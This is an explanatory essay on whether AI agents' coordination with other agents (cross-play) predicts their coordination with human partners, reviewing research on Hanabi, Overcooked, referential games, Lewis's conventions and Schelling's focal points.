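# Whether coordination between AI agents predicts coordination with human partners

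## The question and the ideas it depends on

Human-AI coordination is the study of how well AI agents work with people on tasks where the result depends on both, such as sharing a road or cooking together in a video game. Testing such an agent properly requires human participants, and finding them takes time and money. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers must recruit enough players, that players tire, and that people who play online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. So researchers commonly test an agent with other AI agents first, and sometimes only with them. Whether success in those tests predicts how the agent will do with a person depends largely on what conventions are and where they come from.

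*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty. It describes two agents trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other what they hold. The agents averaged 24.17 points out of 25, a record for two players at the time, partly by using a private code. Taken literally, the hint "red" tells a partner which of their cards are red. Between these agents, "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was safe to play, and the partner played it on the next move in over 80% of cases.

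Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that no human would immediately understand that hint. Likewise, if a person hinted "red" and meant the red card, the agent would probably play a different one. Foerster and his co-authors left play with people to future work, but Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired people with a later agent of this sort. It averaged 23.99 points with its training partner and 9.15 with people.

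### Conventions

Discussions of such codes usually start from the philosopher David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes as arguably the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass safely; if they choose differently, they collide. Neither cares which side they use. If each driver gets 1 point for passing and 0 for a collision, the problem has two equally good solutions, and in each one a driver who switched sides alone would be worse off.

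Intelligence does not help the drivers choose. Suppose the first driver thinks the second will keep right with probability *p*. Keeping right is then worth *p* points and keeping left 1 − *p*, so she should keep right if *p* is more than one half. She can try to find *p* by reproducing the other driver's reasoning, but his choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on without end. Knowing that both drivers are rational and want to avoid a crash doesn't help, because any argument for "right" based on those facts works just as well for "left". Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, conclude that in such cases the parties' expectations about each other determine what they should do, but the practical logic of the situation does not determine those expectations.

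The expectations have to come from somewhere else. Lewis names explicit agreement, salience (one solution stands out, and each party expects the other to notice it) and precedent. He points out that any precedent can be extended in countless ways. Suppose Ana phones Ben, the line drops, and Ana calls back. The next day Ben phones Ana and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that Ana should call back again, or that the original caller should, who is now Ben. Lewis says precedent guides people only because they mostly notice the same analogies. An agent that has only played with a copy of itself has had no occasion to learn which analogies people notice.

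Lewis's full definition is demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
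- there is an incompatible alternative which everyone would want all to follow, if at least all but one followed that instead.

All of this must be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The group can be tiny and the convention can be brief. For Lewis, two people in a rowing boat who fall into a shared rhythm for a few minutes have a convention.

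Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and several are hard to apply to machines. Lepore and Stone observe that honeybees coordinate through their dances without having conventions in Lewis's sense, because an individual bee may have little alternative to dancing as it does. An agent whose behaviour no longer changes after training looks more like the bee than the driver. Bard and colleagues accept that a trained agent's "conventions" are a convenient abstraction, because the agents they study learn what to do in each situation without explicitly encoding any convention. A looser definition is enough for comparing machines with people. In this sense, a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works because the parties expect each other to follow it. For a machine, "expect" need only mean that its behaviour succeeds when its partner follows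 the convention and fails when its partner does not.

### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it was trained with. The private Hanabi code came out of self-play because nothing in the training penalises an odd convention as long as both sides have it. *Convention for One Thought* extends Lewis's account to a single person coordinating with past and future selves, which is similar to self-play.

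In cross-play, researchers test separately trained agents together. They usually report the scores in a square table. The table below gives invented scores, on Hanabi's scale of 0 to 25, for three agents from separate training runs. Each row shows the agent that moves first, and each column shows its partner.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 24 | 2 | 16 |
| **Agent B** | 4 | 25 | 3 |
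| **Agent C** | 18 | 5 | 23 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the self-play scores, which average 24. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 8, although no pairing scores close to that. A and C coordinate fairly well with each other, while B fails with both. Averaged over the four cells it shares with other agents, C scores 10.5, A scores 10 and B scores 3.5. Self-play scores rank them in the opposite order, with B first. The table has no scores with a human partner, and the dispute is over how much people can infer about those from the scores shown.

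Zero-shot coordination means cooperating at first meeting, and researchers use the term in two senses. In the strict sense, which Hu and colleagues introduced, several designers build agents that will have to work together, like firms whose self-driving cars will meet in traffic. The designers can agree on a training method but not on how the agents should behave. Each designer trains an agent separately, and the agents meet once, with no time to adjust. An agent's partner has therefore always been trained by the same method. In the loose sense, the partner can be anyone new. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the loose sense, coordination with novel partners without prior interaction, but uses the strict sense to define the research goal.

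Unlike strict zero-shot coordination, ad hoc teamwork doesn't require teammates to share a training method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction, allowing ad hoc teammates to come from different training algorithms or be human. Work on ad hoc teamwork also tends to give the agent some chance to learn about its partner. Bard and colleagues, for example, proposed letting an agent watch ten games among its future teammates before joining them. A person can be an ad hoc teammate but not a strict zero-shot partner, because the person wasn't trained with the agent's algorithm. Drawing any conclusion about people from a strict zero-shot result therefore requires a further assumption.

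### Three test settings

**Hanabi** is a card game with a deck of 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Each card they place correctly earns a point, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing away from them. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in their partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

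Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify every card it needs to play. Good players therefore make each hint convey more than its literal content. Even beginners do this, reasoning that a partner who points at a card probably wants it played. Scores from different studies are not always comparable, because Bard and colleagues give a team zero if it loses all its lives, whereas Hu and colleagues let it keep its points. The scoring rule hardly affects the results of the agents with the private code (23.92 against 24.17), but it can make a large difference for strangers, who misread each other and lose lives far more often.

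Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game **Overcooked**, in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the score is the total within a fixed time, which was 400 steps in the original experiments. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, but neither knows the other's plans, so both may go for a dish when one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The five original kitchens pose different problems. In one the cooks keep bumping into each other, in another neither can serve a soup alone, and in a third the efficient plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

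In a referential game, one player, the director, describes an item so that another, the matcher, can pick it out from a set. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used ten tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. Each pair played 50 rounds, five for each figure, and swapped roles every round. After each round, both players learned whether the matcher had chosen correctly. The pairs were either same-kind (two people, or two copies of a language model) or mixed (one person and one model).

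The researchers tracked how often the matcher was right, how long the descriptions were, and how much their wording overlapped with earlier descriptions of the same figure. They computed this lexical overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two descriptions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If "ice skater with one arm out" becomes "ice skater", the descriptions share two of six words, an overlap of 0.33. Human pairs typically shorten their descriptions this way over successive rounds. Psychologists call a pair's temporary agreement on how to describe something a conceptual pact. It draws on common ground, the things both partners know and know that they both know.

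### What "predicts" can mean

An agent's score with other agents could predict its score with people in three ways. It could predict the score itself, so if agent C averages 10.5 with unfamiliar agents, it will average about 10.5 with people. It could predict only the ranking, so people will also do best with C, then A, then B, whatever the actual scores. Or a low score could rule an agent out, which would let a research team drop B before recruiting human participants. Hu and colleagues make the third kind of claim when they call high cross-play performance a necessary condition for an agent to do well with people it hasn't played with before.

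One of these claims can be true when another is false. If every agent scored half as much with people as with machines, scores with machines would rank the agents correctly but overstate how well they do with people. If low scorers always failed with people but high scorers did well or badly by chance, a cross-play test could rule out the low scorers but couldn't help in choosing among the rest. Someone deciding whether an agent is good enough to release needs to know how well it will score with people, while a laboratory choosing between two training methods needs only the ranking.

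Checking any of the claims requires scores for the same agents with both machine and human partners, which some recent work reports. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports Overcooked results from cross-play, from games with 73 people, and from games with human proxies, which are models trained on records of human play.

Researchers hold roughly three views about what to expect from such comparisons. The first is that machine partners are a usable proxy for people, because an agent that cannot work with separately trained agents is unlikely to work well with a human. The second is that human conventions come from a particular language, culture and history, so an agent has to learn them from human data. The third is that partners largely create their conventions together as they interact, so an agent's success with a person depends on whether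 the two can do this.

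## The view that machine partners are a usable proxy for people

The arbitrary codes that agents develop in self-play confuse any unfamiliar partner, whether a person or an agent from a separate training run. If two separately trained agents work well together, the most likely explanation is that neither depends on a private code. An agent without one should also work better with people.

Hu and colleagues' main argument for this view, made in 2020, was that if agents from separate runs of one training method cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents trained another way, let alone with people. They called this test, known as cross-play, "a cheap proxy to evaluate whether a training method has potential" for working with humans the agents have not met before.

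*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a more positive rationale. People facing a new coordination problem often reach compatible answers even though they reason about it separately. In the paper's analogy, each training run corresponds to one person's reasoning, and the training method shared by all the runs corresponds to the broadly similar way people approach problems. On this view, a method whose agents reliably find compatible answers has captured part of how people do it.

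Researchers have pursued the idea in two ways. Some try to stop agents from making arbitrary choices, while others train agents with enough variety to cope with whatever choices a partner has made. Both approaches have produced agents that do well with people, but it is often unclear why. An agent may succeed because it happens to share some tendency with people, which cross-play cannot detect, since it compares agents only with one another.

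### Removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, alters the objective of self-play. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Write *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) for the average score when the two players follow policies *π*₁ and *π*₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-Play looks for the pair that maximises

E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))],

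where *φ* is a randomly chosen symmetry of the game and E is the average over all such choices. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, and *φ*(*π*₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. During training, each agent sees its own random rearrangement in every game. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then stops working, because one agent's red may be the other's blue.

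A game with ten levers shows the effect. Two strangers each pull one lever, without communicating, and score only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, they can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead, a self-play pair will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 and score 1 every time. Two agents from separate self-play runs will match only one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. Under Other-Play, the relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so pulling any of them scores only 0.11 in training as well. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap places with, so pulling it scores 0.9 both in training and with a stranger, and Other-Play therefore selects it.

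People trying to coordinate usually know more than the structure of the problem. Two friends who lose each other in New York, for example, can use what they both know about the city to guess where to meet. Hu and colleagues assume that their agents have no such cues.

Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, which Hu and colleagues supplied by hand. Even then, it does not remove some private codes. One of their Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colours are relabelled because it treats them all alike.

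Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play has a more general weakness. Hu and colleagues' argument that it is the best possible method assumes a single best policy, but there can be several that are equally good and incompatible. Suppose two agents must each pull one of two identical levers, twice, and score a point each time they match. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can both repeat the move or both switch. Either rule guarantees the second point, and neither depends on which lever is which, so Other-Play may produce an agent that follows either. An agent that repeats will then fail to match one that switches. Two people would presumably repeat what had just worked, but the Other-Play objective does not favour repeating.

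Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaking rule, which every designer uses to pick the same policy from the equally good ones. They proved that this version is optimal for the problem as they formalised it. But they argued that this result counts against the formalisation, because zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out this kind of arbitrary agreement. They suggested that designers should share only the general idea of an algorithm, not its code, parameters or random seeds, but left a precise definition to later work.

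In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested, without human participants, whether agents coordinate as well with partners from a different implementation of their training method as with partners from the same one. Most cross-play results come from one implementation run with different random seeds, whereas independent designers would each write their own. The team made 22 implementations of Other-Play by varying technical details, and trained eight agents with each to play Yokai, a game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They kept the 11 implementations whose agents played competently. Those agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The usual cross-play test therefore seems a fair substitute for a more thorough test with machine partners, at least for this method and game.

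The human evidence for Other-Play comes from a 2020 study using Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the neural network as well as the random seed. One method was ordinary self-play. The other three added Other-Play, a task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are safe to play or discard, or both Other-Play and the prediction task.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
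|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores barely differ, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone. Basic Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores differ by more than 8 points, and Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from incompatible best policies rather than imperfect training.

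Hu and colleagues tested the agents with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent trained with both additions and one with the self-play agent, in random order, and knew nothing about how either agent worked. Because some decks are much harder than others, two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, against 9.15 for the self-play agent. Pairs lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two.

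These two agents ranked in the same order in cross-play as they did with people, though a random ranking of two agents would be right half the time. Cross-play understated the gap between them, which was about one point with machine partners and 6.6 points with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. The Other-Play agent's group averaged 22.07 in a somewhat harder test that also varied the networks.

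This may be partly because people playing Hanabi have no reason to treat red differently from blue, and Other-Play trains agents to treat the colours alike too. But Other-Play does not always lead agents to human conventions. Hu and colleagues played with an agent trained with Other-Play but without card prediction, and found that it tended to use colour hints to tell a partner to save a card, or followed them with a number hint to clarify the meaning. They noted that experienced players do not typically do this, but that it is easy to understand.

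### Starting from literal meanings

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) does not need the list of symmetries. Its method controls what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. It begins with a fixed policy, *π*₀, usually one that moves at random. The agent then learns a new policy, *π*₁, that makes the best move on the assumption that *π*₀ produced every action so far and *π*₁ will produce every action from now on.

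Suppose the agent's partner hints "green". The agent interprets the hint as if a random player had chosen it, so it learns only that the card is green and cannot develop a code in which "green" means something else. It still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the literal facts.

Repeating the procedure with *π*₁ as the fixed policy produces a level 2 agent, which interprets its partner's hints as if a level 1 agent had given them. Since level 1 agents share useful facts, the level 2 agent also takes a hint as evidence that the card matters. Each further level adds one more step of inference.

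A small test game shows how this differs from self-play. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light at no penalty, or remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses the pair 5 points. She can also end the game and take 1 point. Self-play agents learned to use the light as a code, but about half used it for cats and half for dogs. In cross-play, they scored 10 and −10 about equally often. Level 1 agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner.

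In Hanabi, level 1 agents, which play without conventions, averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Level 4 agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76. Other-Play, retrained with the same network, scored 21.77 in cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* presents the results as "validating the 'ZSC hypothesis'", the idea that gains with separately trained partners carry over to people, but the tests used a human proxy rather than people. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say only that their agents would probably do much better than Other-Play with humans.

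The theory behind the method also shows why high cross-play does not by itself indicate human compatibility. Hu and colleagues prove that a given *π*₀ allows only one *π*₁, so in principle separate runs always agree. (The proof covers games in which players take turns. For simultaneous moves, the designer has to impose an order.) The result holds for any starting policy. Even if *π*₀ were the private code in which "red" means "play your newest card", separate runs would agree, and cross-play scores would match self-play scores just as closely. If the agents suit people, it is because the researchers chose a starting point that people share, the literal meaning of a hint. They were guided by the knowledge that people often reason only a few steps deep and can fall back on plain information with a stranger. They also list things that people do and their agents do not, such as discarding cards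 predictably and introducing new conventions partway through a game.

*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces hint-guess, a game in which literal meanings don't help. Two players each hold five cards, and both can see all ten. Every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows the guesser a card from the hinter's own hand as a clue. Both players score 1 if the guesser picks a card that matches the target, and random play averages 0.28.

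People find this fairly easy. If the target is 2B, they show a 2B or, if they have none, a card with a 2 or a B. Other-Play agents averaged only 0.35 in cross-play, and Off-Belief Learning agents did no better than chance, because giving the clue carries no penalty and reveals no facts about the target. Ma and colleagues also trained agents with a network that processed the features of each possible move together with those of the visible cards. These agents' overall cross-play average was hardly better, at 0.37, but they fell into two groups, one that matched similar cards, as people do, and one that matched the cards with least in common. Agents from separate runs coordinated well within a group, averaging 0.77 in the first and 0.71 in the second, but scored close to zero with agents from the other group.

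Ma and colleagues then asked ten university students to give hints in 15 games each, and to guess from one another's hints. The researchers gave the same 150 hints to agents from the group that matched similar cards. Nobody learned whether a guess was right, so neither side could adapt. With these hints, the agents averaged 0.77 and the students averaged 0.75. Agents and students picked the same card in 80.7% of games.

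The first group's score with people equals its cross-play score, as a good proxy would predict, but the second group's cross-play score is very probably misleading. That score, 0.71, suggests that the second group should do nearly as well with people as the first. Ma and colleagues did not test the second group with the students, but they simulated four situations in which people have an intuitive choice. The agents made that choice less than 10% of the time in every situation, while winning over 90% of their games with one another, so they would very probably fail with a person. Cross-play showed that the agents within each group agreed on something, but the researchers had to know how people play to tell which group to use.

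### Preparing for many partners

An agent doesn't need to make the same choices as its partner if it can adjust to the partner's choices. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to Overcooked with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved three versions of each: one from before training, one from about halfway and one from the end. Because the agents trained separately, they developed different habits, such as moving around the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. The three versions of each agent also differed in skill. The researchers then trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with all 96 partners. The partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

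Like Hu and colleagues, they used unfamiliar machine partners as "a cheap proxy of performance with humans", here to help choose which agents to test with people. These partners were self-play agents of varied design and skill, untrained agents, and a human proxy. With every set of partners, the new agent outscored a self-play agent, an agent trained within a population that all learned together, and an agent trained with a model of human play. Without the early versions, the number of soups delivered per game fell from 11.2 to 6.9 with the varied self-play agents, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with the untrained ones.

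The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents, four in each of five kitchens, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any rival agent (*p* < 0.001 in each comparison). People also preferred it to each rival, though the preference over the agent trained with a model of human play was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). Leaving out the early versions reduced scores with people too.

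This last result is better evidence for the proxy than a single high score, because one change to the training moved scores with machines and with people in the same direction. But the machine test differed from the usual cross-play because Strouse and colleagues deliberately included unskilled partners, who in some ways resemble people new to a game. The human participants spent much of their time standing still. Self-play agents rarely encounter this in a partner, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent had encountered it in training. That agent also divided its cooking between the two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large population of partners.

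### Varying the task instead

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, questioned whether an agent needs a variety of partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, uses ordinary self-play but sets each game in a new Overcooked kitchen, made by a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different ones. In a fixed kitchen, an agent can get by with a memorised routine, such as moving to the third square from the left and picking up whatever is there. That routine fails in a new kitchen, so the agent has to learn the structure of the task. The researchers hoped that this would also make it less dependent on one partner's habits.

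They tested the agent in the five original kitchens, which they had kept out of its training. Its average cross-play score was higher than those of Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, even though both had trained in those kitchens. E3T is a leading method that adds random moves to the partner's play during self-play and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do.

Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of the two hardest kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation again outscored Fictitious Co-Play (*p* < 0.001), but it scored lower than E3T, which it had beaten in cross-play. The comparison with cross-play is inexact because the cross-play average covers all five kitchens. People still rated Cross-Environment Cooperation more highly than E3T and found it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner. It also bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that it lost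 points by adapting to people who were playing inefficiently.

Jha and colleagues believe their agent learned to avoid collisions as a general norm because doing so helps in almost any kitchen. If so, agents can come to share this tendency with people without any human data, as the proxy view requires. Cross-play would still not identify the tendency reliably. Jha and colleagues point out that every run of a method might learn the same strategy, such as always circling clockwise, and the agents would then score well together but badly with anyone who went the other way. To guard against this, they also paired agents from different training methods. In those pairings, Cross-Environment Cooperation did about as well as methods that train with many partners.

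Varying the task does not always prevent private conventions, however. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation coped well when the goals moved, but much less well with an unfamiliar partner. Even in Overcooked, separately trained agents of this kind split into those that circled clockwise and those that circled anticlockwise. The researchers therefore varied both partners and environments, training an agent with a population of such partners across many kitchens. In the reported results, this agent came first both in cross-play and with people, so cross-play did identify the best human partner in this case.

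Another recent approach makes the machine partners more like people without recording human play. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. Its simulated partners take roughly as long as a person to react, need a short recovery period after each action, and miss small changes in speed or tilt. Preliminary results suggest that these partners play more like people than unrestricted agents do. Agents trained with them match the strongest rivals in cross-play.

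Some researchers now report several kinds of test side by side. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, covers self-play, cross-play, human proxies and real people. Simmons and colleagues still call cross-play the standard measure of zero-shot coordination. They have designed a study with human participants to test whether it ranks agents in the same order as people do, but they had not yet run it when they published in October 2026.

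## The view that human conventions must be learned from human data

When several conventions would work equally well, which one people use depends on history and psychology. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, and an agent could master every other aspect of driving without being able to work out which side each country uses. Those who hold this view conclude that an agent has to learn such facts from human behaviour, usually from records of it.

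*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) calls language the clearest example. Agents trained from scratch in a game with free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English, so they would do badly with an English speaker. Better cross-play scores would not solve the problem, since every agent could learn the same invented language.

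This view can also explain why some methods do well with people without using any records of human play. In Off-Belief Learning and in Ma and colleagues' hint-guess study, the researchers themselves supplied the information about people. That is practical when someone can state the relevant convention in a sentence, but much harder for a whole language or a complicated game.

### Focal points

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) provides the classic evidence that people coordinate on features the payoffs leave out. Schelling, an economist, gave puzzles to an informal sample of people who could not communicate with each other. In one puzzle, two people win a prize if they both name heads or both name tails. The prize is the same for either side, but 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. In another, people had to meet a stranger in New York without having arranged a place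 or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

Schelling called such solutions focal points, and Lewis later drew on them for his idea of salience. Schelling wrote that what stands out depends on "time and place and who the people are". His respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which he thought might explain their preference for Grand Central. Most people lost in a circular area might head for its centre, but if the area were irregular, only mathematicians would expect to meet at its centre of gravity.

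In Schelling's coin puzzle, an agent that reasons only from the payoffs has to guess between heads and tails, so it will match a person half the time. It will also match another agent of the same kind half the time, and that score doesn't show that a better answer exists. An agent that always says "heads" would match 86% of Schelling's respondents.

Some focal points follow from the structure of a problem. When Schelling gave people a map with many houses and one crossroads, most went to the crossroads, and when the map had many crossroads and one house, most went to the house. An agent could learn to choose whichever feature is unique without observing a person, much as Other-Play selects the one lever that differs from the rest.

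If focal points depend on a shared background, people from different countries should find it harder to coordinate. *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) gave adapted versions of Schelling's puzzles to 199 people from 45 countries in an online survey. The table shows the share of people who gave the most common answer.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | Schelling | Abitbol |
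|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 86% | 69% |
| Choose a time to meet | Noon | Nearly all | 30% |
| Tick one of 16 squares | Upper left | 59% | 18% |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 in each | 88% | 83% |

Agreement was weaker in the international sample than in Schelling's on all four puzzles. Two people drawn at random from Schelling's sample would name the same side of the coin about 75% of the time, compared with about 57% for two people from the international sample. Agreement fell least on the equal split. It is the only division that stays the same if someone swaps the labels on the piles, so an agent might find it without studying people.

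However, the survey gives only limited support to the idea that culture explains the difference. Abitbol found no clear differences between the answers of different cultural groups, although the result for the meeting time was borderline (*p* = 0.048). Telling people that their partner came from another culture made no significant difference either. The respondents all understood English and belonged to TED's online community, so they may have had more in common than their nationalities suggest. If people everywhere prefer heads, an agent still could not derive that preference from the payoffs, but data from one group could help it coordinate with many others.

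### Why competition is different

Self-play without human data has produced agents that beat the best human players at chess and Go. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges in such a game, it reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, which in a balanced game means not losing on average. Every equilibrium of such a game has this property, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018, *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*).

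Carroll and colleagues use two small games to illustrate that an unexpected move by an opponent can only help an agent, while an unexpected move by a partner can ruin its plan. In both games, the agent moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the agent chooses the branch where it expects at least 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch where good play by both would earn 8 points, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

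A cooperative game can have several incompatible equilibria, such as keeping left and keeping right on a narrow road. Self-play finds one of them, but not necessarily the one people use.

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in Overcooked. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of the five kitchens and divided the records into two sets. They then used behavioural cloning, training a model on each set to predict what a person would do in a given situation. A new agent trained with one model as its partner, and the other model stood in for a human partner in tests. The agents used for comparison learned without human data, either through self-play or in a population of agents that trained together.

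The rivals scored very well with agents of their own type but much worse with the human proxy, often lower than an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with the human model did far better with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (*p* < 0.01). It did best in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of its rivals in the other two. In some cases, it scored higher with a human partner than two people did playing together.

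The agents trained without the human model often failed because of rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and it would wait for a person to serve soup from that pot while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and adapted more readily to a person's route.

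The advantage was smaller with people than with the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this was because people learned to work around the rivals' habits, which the proxy could not do. They also suspect that the quality of the human model mattered. The model imitated people poorly in two of the kitchens, and the agent trained with it did worse there.

It is less clear that the agent benefited from learning *human* habits in particular. The human model played more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may simply have prepared its partner for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also have made an agent more robust, yet the population-trained agent had the same problems. But they accepted that training across a sufficiently wide range of situations might recover most of the lost performance,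 and proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Jha and colleagues later did this with some success. Fictitious Co-Play, which used no human data, even scored higher with human partners than an agent trained with a model of human play. So in Overcooked, human data clearly improved on ordinary self-play, but an agent can play well with people without having trained on human data.

### Adding a few observations to self-play

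An agent may need only enough human data to tell which convention people follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, is based on this idea. The agent learns to play well through self-play, and a small sample of behaviour from the group it will join steers it towards that group's convention.

Using *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) again for the average score of two policies, the first agent learns to maximise

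*J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) + *λ* Σ log *π*₁(*s*, *a*).

The sum covers every observation in which a member of the group took action *a* in situation *s*, and *π*₁(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent would take that action. The weight *λ* sets how much the observations count. If the agent is certain to take the observed action, the logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. The logarithm is −0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. Keeping left therefore scores worse than keeping right if the sample shows people keeping right, even though both would score equally well in self-play.

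Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in a traffic game where ten agents move around a grid. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent trained in one kind of group did badly in the other. Given 20 observations, two for each driver, agents trained with the new method learned the convention of the group they were about to join. Behavioural cloning alone could not produce a competent driver from so little data.

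The method also helped in a simple language game. A speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and told a listener using one of 20 symbols. There are 6,840 possible codes that give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separate self-play runs could not understand each other. A speaker could copy an existing code directly from a small sample because it only had to learn three symbols. A listener also had to learn to navigate, and succeeded only when the researchers combined the sample with self-play.

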